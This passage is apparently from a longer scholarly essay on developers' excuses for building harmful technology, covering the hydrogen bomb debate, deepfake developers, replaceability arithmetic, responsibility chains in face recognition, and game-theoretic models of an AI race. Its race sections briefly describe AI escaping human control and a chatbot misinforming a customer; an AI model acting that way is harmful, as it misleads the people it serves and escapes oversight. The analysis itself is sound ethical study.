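In March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed a new design. Earlier designs had used an atomic bomb to heat the hydrogen fuel. The new one, as far as the declassified record shows, used X-rays from the atomic bomb to squeeze the fuel to a very high density. This removed many of the technical obstacles. Oppenheimer hosted a review of the programme in June and, according to Teller, warmly supported the new approach. The United States exploded its first full-scale device in the autumn of 1952.

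Physicists later disagreed about whether someone was bound to find this design. Bethe wrote in 1952 that it came from a series of accidents and a moment of inspiration, and that the earlier calculations would have made nearly any other scientist give up. Teller presented it as a natural outgrowth of previous work. Each man had a stake in his version, since Teller was complaining that Los Alamos had been too slow and Bethe was defending it. But if Bethe was right, Teller was very hard to replace, and the bomb would have come later without him.

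Teller's own testimony also fits badly with the idea that one person's refusal changes nothing. He had told Fermi that nobody could prevent the bomb, but at a government hearing in 1954 he said that the United States would have had the Super about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given it his moral support in 1945. He may have exaggerated the delay, because he was criticizing Oppenheimer at the time.

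### Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" testimony

The 1954 hearing was about whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the main issues. Explaining how scientists respond to an idea like the Teller-Ulam design, he said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He said that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success, and that this had been true of the atomic bomb.

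It is good evidence that Oppenheimer was drawn to an elegant solution and thought that others were too. It also fits his behaviour in June 1951. Galison and Bernstein agree that some physicists found the new design attractive for purely technical reasons.

This account of why resistance faded leaves out a lot. Fermi began working on the bomb after Truman's decision, and Bethe agreed to consult after the Korean War broke out, both before anyone had a sweet design. Bethe joined in earnest after the breakthrough because he thought the United States was now in a race it had to win. He had always left open the possibility of helping if the Soviets seemed likely to get the weapon. The new design made the work more attractive and a Soviet bomb more likely in the same month, so we can't tell from the timing whether a given physicist was drawn by the design or afraid of a Soviet bomb. Some had probably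 also concluded that opposition was futile.

Oppenheimer's description doesn't fit what happened in 1949 either. The committee argued about the Super before anyone knew how to build it, though its members expected it to work. Fermi told the hearing that in his opinion "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In 1952, more than a year after he had seen the new design, Oppenheimer served on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first full-scale test.

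He was also testifying before people who could end his career as a government adviser. If his opponents suspected that he had resisted the bomb out of disloyalty, it helped him to say that he had changed his mind once the physics looked promising. In an exchange in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said that the committee had told the Commission its opposition couldn't be unqualified and permanent. His questioner then read out the annex Oppenheimer had signed, which said that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that it had opposed the programme as a whole. Galison and Bernstein warn that historians who rely too heavily on the hearing's transcript divide the physicists into two fixed camps, when most of them had switched sides at least once.

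We can't know whether the Soviets would have held back if the Americans had. Acheson thought it absurd to expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. The Soviets exploded a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, twenty months after the Americans had tested one that a plane could carry. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later argued that the United States had been far enough ahead to risk waiting. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, his article on the committee's declassified report, he judges its opposition to the bomb basically correct. His argument shows that waiting might have been fairly safe, but not that it would have stopped the Soviet programme.

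### What deepfake developers said about inevitability

Open-source developers publish their code for anyone to copy, so they have better grounds than most people for saying they can't stop a technology. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports eleven interviews with people involved in an open-source program for making deepfakes.

The program grew out of a face-swapping algorithm that an anonymous user had posted on Reddit. More than 500 people were often online at once in the project's chat server and message board, where they traded technical help and showed off their work. The project's leaders had published a statement that they would not support non-consensual or otherwise unethical uses, and in their rules they threatened to immediately ban anyone who even discussed pornographic material. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019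 study that found 96 percent of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography.

Many participants thought further development was inevitable. One said that if the project shut down and deleted everything that day, people would use other programs. A leader discussing a likely attempt to influence an election with the software said the people behind it would otherwise have used a competitor. He also said this sort of thing would happen whether or not he took part. Another participant compared progress to a steam engine that nobody could stop. Some dismissed regulation as naive, and one of them said "this genie's out of the bottle".

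The developers were right that some way of making deepfakes will survive, since nobody can recall code that thousands of people have downloaded. But they had also rewritten the program and were working to make it easier to use and its results more realistic. One participant pointed out that people who want to make abusive pornography mostly care about the result, not how the software works. He thought built-in restrictions would stop a lot of them, though not skilled programmers. Others said that the effort of making a convincing fake was itself a safeguard. If so, each improvement weakens that safeguard, and the inevitability of deepfakes in general doesn't show that these improvements were inevitable too.

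The developers had also given up some of their control by choice. One leader complained that he couldn't limit what people did with the program, but he had helped choose the licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. By the time of the interviews, he was largely right that he couldn't restrict use through the licence, because changing it would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors.

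Outside pressure did change the project in other ways, because the people who said nobody could stop the technology still cared a great deal whether others could find their version of it. Google had removed the project from search results, and GitHub, which hosts its code, had put it behind a login wall. One leader said that the public statement was a response to this. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions, and adopted a code of conduct as a condition of removing the login wall.

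Eleven interviews are too few to show how common these beliefs are among AI developers. All the participants were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and they answered a recruitment message that a project leader had posted. Widder and colleagues chose the project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, and they caution that people may not act as they say they do in interviews. The participants had been involved for a median of two years, so the interviews can't show whether a belief in inevitability drew them to the project, as Sykes and Matza might expect, or developed after they joined.

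### Whether a replacement makes refusal pointless

A developer who says "they would only replace me" may be repeating what his employer has told him. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) describe a company building a tool to guide hiring. Its developers notice that the tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing this might make it perform worse. They tell their managers, who are indifferent and may threaten to replace them. The example is a composite of what developers had told the three researchers at conferences, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

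Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Society would do best if every developer refused to build harmful systems, but refusing harms the individual developer so much that most don't. They say companies face the same problem, since a company that slows down to do the work ethically may lose out to a competitor that doesn't.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit took one bowl, he would plainly harm one villager. Instead, each takes a single bean from every bowl and claims that he has harmed nobody, because nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when it takes a hundred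 such acts to do a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it.

This is a good answer to an engineer who says his part in a large project is too small to matter. It works less well against the claim that someone else would do his part. If a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who drops out, a bandit who goes home saves no beans.

In practice, a replacement is rarely certain. Suppose that an AI system will harm 1,000 people over the next ten years, at 100 a year, and that the project will fail unless someone fills a particular job. If the developer in that job quits, the company has a 90 percent chance of finding a replacement who does exactly the same work. Quitting still reduces the expected harm by 10 percent, or 100 people. If hiring the replacement takes three months, the delay may help as well. If the harm will end on a fixed date, perhaps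 because a new law takes effect, the delay spares 25 people in the 90 percent of cases where a replacement is found, which reduces the expected harm by about another 22 people. If the harm would instead start and finish three months later, the delay helps much less.

If *p* is the chance of a replacement, *H* is the expected harm and *d* is the harm that a delay prevents, then quitting prevents (1 − *p*) × *H* + *p* × *d*. A developer who says that quitting would change nothing claims that both terms are close to zero.

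He can make a stronger case by pointing out that other companies may build the system even if his own fails. If there is also a 90 percent chance that one of them will, and the two chances are independent, his quitting prevents the harm altogether only 1 percent of the time. That works out to ten people in this example, plus the value of any delay. Ten people is still a lot to set against one person's career, though losing a career matters too, and a developer with a family to support may reasonably take that into account.

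Developers may also overestimate how easy they are to replace. Wheeler told Feynman he was terrified by the shortage of people to assess ideas and do early design work, which suggests he would have struggled to find a substitute for Feynman. A company that pays a very high salary to get a particular researcher probably doesn't think the next applicant would do just as well, and the researcher shouldn't assume so either when deciding whether to refuse.

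### Ten teams that each expect the others to continue

The calculation changes again when many people reason in the same way. Suppose that ten teams could each build a dangerous system, and that all the harm follows if even one of them does. Suppose also that nobody else would build it if all ten stopped. Each team continues because it expects the other nine to continue. If they do, each team is right that withdrawing alone would achieve nothing. But the others continued largely because they made the same prediction, and the ten teams could have prevented the harm by stopping together.

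How replaceable a team is therefore depends on how likely the others are to go ahead. If each of the other nine has an independent 50 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 99.8 percent. If each has only a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to about 61 percent, so a team that stops has about a 39 percent chance of preventing the harm. A team that stops publicly may have a better chance, if its example or reasons make the others less likely to continue.

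Fermi and Rabi proposed their pledge to solve a similar problem between two sides. They wanted the United States and its rival each to stop on condition that the other did, and they had a way to detect cheating.

Strümke and colleagues propose a binding professional code to help individual developers, like those in medicine. A doctor who refuses to do something unethical can point to a public standard, and her employer will have trouble finding another doctor willing to break it. In the calculation, such a code would lower *p*. They add that if no company could find developers willing to do unethical work, the dilemma between companies would disappear too.

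To work fully, the code would need almost every developer to comply, which would be difficult to achieve. Doctors need a licence to practise, but anyone can write software, and a company that needs only a handful of engineers might find them among people who have never accepted the code. A code that only some developers follow would still help where the work needs rare skills, because refusals by a small group then matter more.

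Some people think this arithmetic misses the point. A hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that his client could have hired someone else. Glover discusses a view of this sort, from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a decent person may be unable to keep evil out of the world but can refuse to let it come through him. Someone who accepts this can admit that he is completely replaceable and still refuse. Bethe said something close to it in 1950, when he called work on the Super morally wrong. But he also called it unwise for the nation's security and left open the possibility of returning to the work if war came, so consequences mattered to him too.

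### The careful developer who stays

So far the replacement has done exactly the same work. If the replacement would do it worse, a developer may have a positive reason to stay. Suppose a careless developer's system would harm 1,000 people and a careful developer's would harm 600. If the careful developer quits and there is a 90 percent chance that a careless one takes over, the expected harm is 900 people, so staying would spare an expected 300. Leaving aside the effects of delay, staying is better if she would reduce the harm by more than 10 percent. This is the best version of the replaceability argument, and it gets stronger as a replacement becomes more likely.

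Ulam gave a version of this argument to explain his own work on the hydrogen bomb. He thought that people shouldn't start projects that might lead to something horrible, but that once the possibility existed, it was safer with scientists, who were used to objective judgment, than with demagogues or with politicians who didn't understand it. But Truman and his advisers, not the scientists, decided what happened to the bomb. When the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge on the advisory committee ran out in 1952, Truman did not reappoint them.

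The deepfake developers made a similar case. One project leader argued that if he built filters into the program, someone would copy the code and remove them, and users would move to the copy, which would have no ethical rules or moderators. Keeping the program unrestricted, he argued, kept those users in a community that refused to help with pornography. This is plausible, and the moderation seems to have been real. But another project leader said that automatic crash reports sometimes showed him that people were using the software for pornography. He could have banned them. Instead, he tried not to read those details and used the reports to fix bugs. The careful developers' work also improved the software for the users they disapproved of.

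A careful developer can do more harm than a careless one if she is better at the job, because the system may then arrive sooner or work well enough for many more people to use it. In the example, if her skill doubled the number of people exposed to the system, the 600 would become 1,200 and she would do better to leave. She also needs the authority to act on her concerns. An engineer who notices a danger but can't delay a release or change the design will produce much the same system as her replacement would have.

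Most people probably think they are more careful than whoever would replace them, and they can't all be right. Someone who stays because she believes this should be able to name what she has changed that a replacement would have left alone, and say in advance what would make her leave.

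## Placing responsibility with users, employers or future benefits

A developer can admit that a system will hurt people and still say that preventing the harm isn't her job. She may say it's the job of the people who use the system, or of the manager, client or legislator who decided what she should build. Or she may promise that the system will eventually do enough good to make up for the harm.

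An invented example helps show when these answers are fair. A company develops a face-matching component, software that scores how similar two faces look. An integrator buys it and builds it into a video surveillance package, which a reseller sells to a police force. An officer uses the package to look for a shoplifter. The system returns the name of a man who was at home that day, and the police arrest him.

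Suppose the component wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. If the police compare the shoplifter's face with a million photographs, they should expect about ten false matches. The developer can easily work this out, but the officer can't because nobody has told him the error rate.

### Leaving misuse to the user

Tool neutrality is the view that a technology is neither good nor bad and that only its users are responsible for harm. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), Orr and Davis interviewed 21 people who developed AI in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. One compared supplying technology to building guns for a living, saying that a soldier shoots someone, "but you just did your job and you made the tool".

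*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports a similar view from its 57 interviews with AI professionals. One interviewee, called Edward in the paper, said AI was just a collection of methods with no moral component. He said the Chinese government could use it to track dissidents, and someone else could use it to monitor whales.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the view that technology is value-neutral in 2014. He argued that values guide choices, and a bridge or a gun doesn't choose anything. He added that nobody can see a value in a physical object. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) reply that hardly anyone thinks values are literally inside objects, and that critics of neutrality only need to show that a design gives good reason to expect certain effects when people use it. They also point out that some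 AI systems do choose between options, and cite experiments with text-based games in which agents behaved more ethically when programmers had given them a model of morality.

The point about design applies to the face-matching component, but the point about agents doesn't, because the component doesn't pursue goals of its own. If the software always displays its best match, however poor, and never shows the runners-up, it will tend to produce false accusations even when honest officers use it.

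Even if Pitt is right that objects are neutral, that doesn't help the developer much. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just threatened his wife can't excuse himself by saying that knives are also good for chopping vegetables, because he knew what was likely to happen.

Developers who leave responsibility with users also tend not to give them the information they need. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies, ranging from a small healthcare software firm to a consultancy with more than 100,000 employees. All six said that ethics was useful but that their development practices took no account of it. Most could list steps they had taken to limit harm, but thought it was then up to users to stay safe, for example by treating the system's suggestions critically.

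But the same developers thought users had little to gain from knowing how the systems worked. One said that the paper plant workers who used his company's system didn't know what happened inside it and didn't need to. Another wondered how to tell users that the information might be imperfect, but admitted to not having really spoken to them. Vakkuri and colleagues see a conflict here, since people can't judge a system's advice if they don't understand it. The developers may still have been right that plant workers don't need to study neural networks, but workers do need to know how often and in what conditions the suggestions are wrong, which is much easier to explain.

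*Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) found the same attitude in eight interviews about three healthcare projects in Finland. One team was building a speech-based tool that could affect the diagnosis of memory illnesses and included a test people could take unsupervised. The developers thought it was enough to leave responsibility with the user and stress that the tool didn't make the formal diagnosis. Someone with a failing memory who takes the test alone is poorly equipped for that responsibility.

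Together these two studies cover only fourteen interviews, and some of the same researchers worked on both, so the studies can't show how common the attitude was even in 2019.

In the shoplifting case, the officer bears some responsibility, because he could have checked where the man was that day before arresting him. If the package had listed ten names and warned that all of them might be wrong, the developer could fairly say that the police had misused it. But if it displayed one name and the word "match", the officer used it much as its makers should have expected.

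### Deferring to clients, managers and the law

Most people who build AI work for someone else, and the practitioners Orr and Davis interviewed often said that more powerful people set the terms. Many put the law ahead of ethics, which one called "nice to think about". Another relied on his employer's values, calling the company "highly, highly ethical", but couldn't remember what the letters in its motto stood for. A third said he could advise clients and would refuse to break the law for them, but that the decision was ultimately theirs.

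The researchers still accepted some of the responsibility. They recognised that some technical choices were theirs alone, because nobody else understood those choices, and some worried that they had chosen badly.

Deferring to others is often right, but people can only decide about what they know. Elected legislators, for example, have a better claim than a software engineer to decide whether the police may use face recognition. Orr and Davis found that clients had the power while practitioners had the technical knowledge. One practitioner said that accountability never came up with clients because "they don't understand what they don't understand". Another said that when executives ask data scientists simply to maximise profit, the company can end up advertising on a neo-Nazi site that nobody at the company wanted to support, because the site's visitors click a lot. The executives didn't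 know what their goal would lead to, and the data scientists didn't think it was their place to question it.

These interviews took place before chatbots based on large language models became popular, but later studies mostly had similar findings. Brown and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Stahl and others of 42 people who worked with AI and similar systems. All of them knew that ethics was an issue, but many felt they lacked the training to deal with it beyond technical matters such as bias. In another 2022 study, Madaio and others spoke to 33 practitioners at three technology companies and found that the companies often put customers ahead of groups that a system might disadvantage.

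Anthis and colleagues interviewed 44 people about AI, 30 of them in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 taking part both times. The researchers found participants through LinkedIn events about AI, and this group was probably more senior and better connected than most practitioners. When participants discussed who was responsible for AI's harms, they most often blamed the data. Simon, who sold customer service tools, said that a computer is only as biased as what people put into it. He also described AI as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody understanding the whole process.

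However, the people who collected the data and those who decided it was good enough are responsible for it, and in many cases the developer made that decision. One developer, Manish, made roughly this point when he said that his colleagues couldn't close their eyes and say "data in, data out".

Some interviewees also left hard choices to others. Marco, who had a senior job in AI policy, said he told people that their goals conflicted, that they would have to choose, and that nobody would hold either choice against them. But when a government offered Erik's company a project to automate decisions about university scholarships, he blocked it and tried to persuade the officials that it was a bad idea. So an employee can sometimes refuse a client, at least if he is senior enough.

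Other experts place more of the responsibility with developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated, from 1 to 5, different groups' responsibility for addressing 24 risks. For nearly every risk, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5, while people affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3. One expert reasoned that developers choose the design and the default settings. The experts gave similarly high ratings to those who govern AI, so they would agree with the Australian practitioners that lawmakers have a large part to play, but they would probably disagree that this leaves developers with only a small one.

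The developer of the face-matching component can reasonably let legislators decide whether the police should have such tools. But she still has to decide whether she should tell her manager about the ten false matches. Doing so would take a few minutes, and she doesn't need to wait for a law or a client to require it.

### Search and rescue, and other promised benefits

Researchers can also justify developing harmful technology on moral grounds by citing hypothetical future benefits, while playing down or ignoring its harms. Jackson and Scott (2026) call this "sidepromising" in *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*.

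Jackson and Scott's main example is search and rescue. They searched the proceedings of two robotics conferences over the last twenty years and found the phrase in 155 papers at one and about 192 at the other. A few research groups have built rescue robots, including one with a conveyor belt that pulls an injured person inside. Much of the other work is only about searching, and a drone that can find a lost hiker can also find someone a government wants to kill. One collection of training images for rescue drones includes people running and people who appear to be hiding under cars. Jackson and Scott concede that a flood might leave someone under a car, but think it more natural to assume the person is hiding from the drone.

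The paper is a work in progress, and its evidence is illustrative. Jackson and Scott didn't take a random sample or count how many of the papers were sidepromising, and they acknowledge that some mention rescue only in passing. They also find that the number of people ever rescued with the help of drones, according to a manufacturer, is about equal to the number killed by drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010 alone. This shows that drones have killed many people, but the argument also requires evidence that research on rescue contributed to those deaths, which the comparison doesn't provide.

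Their criticism of face recognition research is easier to check, because it concerns what researchers leave out of their papers. They write that researchers often treat face recognition as an abstract classification problem and higher accuracy as obviously good, although everyone in the field must know that police and armies use it. They think fairness research should meet the same standard, so a paper on reducing errors for people with darker skin should also discuss what police can do with a more accurate tool.

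Suppose the developer says that her component will help to find missing children. It may, but she should then be able to name a customer who wants it for that purpose, and to say later how many children it found. She should also explain why finding children requires her to sell it to the police without publishing its error rate. A future benefit can justify a harm that is necessary to achieve it, but this harm is unnecessary, because search teams would find just as many children if the software came with a warning.

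Jackson and Scott suggest giving researchers eight years to back up such promises with evidence. If a researcher wrote that a robot would be useful for rescue but didn't add evidence in that time that it had been, the publisher would remove the claim or note that it hadn't come true. Eight years may be too short for basic research, whose benefits can take decades and depend on other people's work. But a benefit that remote and uncertain should count for less against a harm that is likely next year.

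### When every party disclaims control

The developer has a good defence in the principle that responsibility should follow control. It is unfair to blame people for what they couldn't prevent, and it doesn't make anyone safer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a fuller version, in which regulators allocate responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The organisation that uses the AI would still have primary responsibility. In the example, the parties might compare like this:

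| Party | What it could foresee | What it could change | What that would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | False matches in large searches | Default settings, published error rates, terms of sale | Little for publishing; perhaps some lost sales |
| Integrator | That surveillance footage is worse than the photographs used in testing | How results appear on screen; testing with real cameras | A few weeks' work |
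| Reseller | That the police will use it to identify suspects | Warnings and training; whether to sell | A day's training, or the sale |
| Police force | That a match could be wrong, if someone says so | A rule requiring other evidence before an arrest | A few hours per case |

Each party could have made the arrest less likely, most of them easily, yet each can truthfully say that it wasn't in control. The developer never dealt with the police, the integrator didn't write the matching software, the reseller didn't write any software, and the police couldn't look inside the package. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly redirect blame to another part of the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by Widder and Nafus (2023) in which engineers took responsibility only for the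 components they directly controlled. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), the same thing can happen inside one company, where teams and managers can share responsibility so widely that no single person has to answer for the result.

Some risks also appear only when the parts are combined. If the developer measured her software's error rate on passport photographs, footage from a ceiling camera might raise it from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. A search of a million faces would then produce about a hundred false matches. The developer doesn't know about the cameras and the integrator may not know about the passport photographs, so neither can predict this without asking the other.

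The developer also partly chooses how much control she has. She could have required buyers to report wrongful arrests, or kept the right to withdraw the software from customers who misused it. Holding her responsible only for what she controls gives her a reason to give up control and avoid finding out what happens. The deepfake project's leaders similarly gave up control when they chose an unrestricted licence. It is fairer to judge her by the control she could reasonably have kept.

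Blaming one party also doesn't have to mean blaming another less. If the officer was reckless, that doesn't make it any more acceptable for the developer to have kept quiet about the error rate.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build or use AI, and lists denying responsibility as one of six common responses. Courts and regulators don't have to accept such a denial. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when a passenger complained that the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. American regulators fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice, although the company was only an intermediary.

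Enforcement is harder across borders. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, hasn't complied with fines under European data protection law, and Pi and colleagues attribute this to the company having no establishment or assets in the European Union. If the developer in the example were similarly out of reach, the police force would have to use its power as a customer and refuse to buy the package until someone disclosed the error rate.

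## The argument from national competition

Under the race argument, a developer can accept responsibility for the harm a system may do and still say she has to build it, because a worse government will otherwise build it first. American physicists and officials made this argument about the Soviet Union in the debate over the hydrogen bomb, and American AI companies now make it about China.

Developers who make the race argument claim that refusing to build a system would make things worse, because an enemy would build it instead. This is a stronger claim than saying that someone else would do the work anyway, which implies only that refusing would change nothing. If they are right, they have more than an excuse for building the system, and may even have a duty to build it.

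### Five premises

Anyone who uses the argument to justify racing has to defend five claims:

- A rival is trying to build the capability.
- The rival could get it first.
- The world would be worse off if the rival did.
- The rival wouldn't hold back even if we did.
- Racing doesn't create a bigger danger than the one it is meant to prevent.

The argument from national competition depends on several claims, and people often defend one and take the others for granted. A chart of improving Chinese models, for example, is evidence that China could catch up, but it is very weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants or how it would respond to an offer of mutual restraint.

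The argument also depends on how much the winner would gain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI systems to take over most AI research. The country with the best systems would then improve them fastest, so even a small lead would keep growing. Eventually that country could design weapons that neutralise its rivals' defences, perhaps including their nuclear forces, with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a lead of only months could be decisive if progress became this rapid.

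Others use "race" to mean a much milder competition. David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology rather than China's, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A country can come second in that competition and recover, as countries that were late to build railways did. The threat of permanent subjugation could justify risks that a loss of export sales could not. So it is misleading to describe the stakes as the dominance doctrine does and then cite competition for export markets as proof that such a race is under way.

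The claim that a rival's victory would be worse depends on how each country would use its power after winning, which is harder to judge than how their governments compare now. Someone may much prefer American democracy to Chinese one-party rule and still worry about what any government would do with unmatched power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator in the United States.

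Even if all five claims are true, they justify only measures that help win the competition. They might justify building a chip factory quickly, but it is much less obvious that they justify exempting a company from a rule about chatbots and children.

### Two games

Whether a rival would match our restraint depends partly on what it stands to gain by cheating. Suppose that two countries can each race or hold back, and that we score each outcome by how good it is for each country:

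| Outcome | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the first game, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would get 3 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its own.

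In the second game, a country that races alone may lose control of what it builds, and this danger cuts its payoff from 4 to 2. If a country expects its rival to hold back, it now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2, so mutual restraint is stable.

Restraint still isn't guaranteed in the second game, because a country that expects its rival to race will do better by racing too, which gives it 1 instead of 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice when *p* is more than one half. In the first game, racing is always worth 1 more than holding back, however much the countries trust each other.

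If the real situation resembles the second game, people who insist that the rival is bound to race can help cause the race they predict. If it resembles the first, goodwill won't suffice, and the countries need a way to catch and punish cheating. Cheating gains a country 1 in the first game, so an expected penalty of more than 1 would deter it. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a penalty of 3 would be enough. Fermi and Rabi could rely on detecting test explosions, but training an AI model produces no explosion. Rendall and colleagues consider it a key question whether anyone could verify an agreement on AI and whether governments would accept the monitoring.

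The second game understates the danger in one way, because two countries racing each other are probably more likely to lose control than one racing alone. Suppose this lowers the payoff when both race from 1 to −1. If a country that holds back still gets 0, it should hold back no matter what its rival does. But it gets 0 only if its rival's mistakes can't hurt it. An AI that escaped human control in China would also threaten Americans, and if that lowers the payoff for holding back from 0 to −2, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. The disagreement is then about whether joining a race adds more danger than it removes by giving the more careful country a chance to win.

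### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied this with a model in which safety is a matter of degree. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

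When *µ* is large, skill and resources matter a lot and a team gains little by cutting corners. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Even an enmity of 1 may be realistic. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three feared that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

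Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it, where *s* is the safety level that all the teams have chosen. But with *n* teams, it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the lower safety adds ε to the chance of a disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*). If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

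When *µ* and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent, but it falls to 60 percent if they halve their enmity.

The surprising finding is about information. For two teams and a *µ* of 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of a disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
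|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% |

When the teams know everything and enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. If it were any more careful, the other team could cut its own safety, overtake, and still have some chance of success. A leader that is 1 ahead can be completely safe. So teams that know they are close take enormous risks. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks, but a strong team expects to win and can be more careful. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that if *µ* and enmity are both low, it can be safer for the teams to know everything than to know only their own capabilities.

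*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Nicholas Emery, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, limits the finding further. In the earlier model, the team with even the smallest advantage is certain to win. If luck also plays a part, cutting corners becomes a less reliable way to win. Knowing about rivals then has a clearer benefit, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads nearly always decide the race. Emery and colleagues also allow for disasters that the loser causes, and find that the race gets more dangerous as the loser's carelessness matters more.

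AI research involves much luck, so the later model is probably more realistic. But in both models, the teams learn only true information about each other. A government that wrongly believes its rival is close behind may cut corners on safety unnecessarily.

Neither model includes war, which Rendall and colleagues consider one of the three main dangers of a race, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI. Countries have attacked rivals that seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over seemingly harmless research, but think the risk would grow if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the risk because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

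### Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the effort to build an atomic bomb because he feared that German scientists would build one. He reasoned that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one. He moved from Britain to Los Alamos in early 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, said at a dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb. He asked to leave and was gone by the end of December.

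Nearly everyone else stayed. Rotblat wrote that colleagues with moral doubts most often said they stayed out of scientific curiosity, because they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right before debating the weapon's use. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. He believed that most scientists on the project had no moral doubts and were content to leave the decision to others.

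Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue building the bomb, but it wasn't the race argument, because the scientists weren't afraid that Japan would build one first. People who had joined to stop a German bomb needed to decide again whether they wanted to build one. By then they had jobs, friends and a half-finished weapon. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose.

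Rotblat's departure doesn't show that his colleagues were wrong to stay. He had learned something about the German programme, and a junior scientist who hadn't would have had much less reason to leave. His colleagues also had little chance to consider his reasons, because he had agreed to tell them he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland.

Rotblat's reason for building the bomb implied a condition for stopping, and he stopped when it was met. His example suggests a test for anyone who justifies speed by pointing to a rival. An AI company that says it must hurry because of China should be able to say in advance what evidence about China would persuade it to slow down.

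### Who invokes China, and for what

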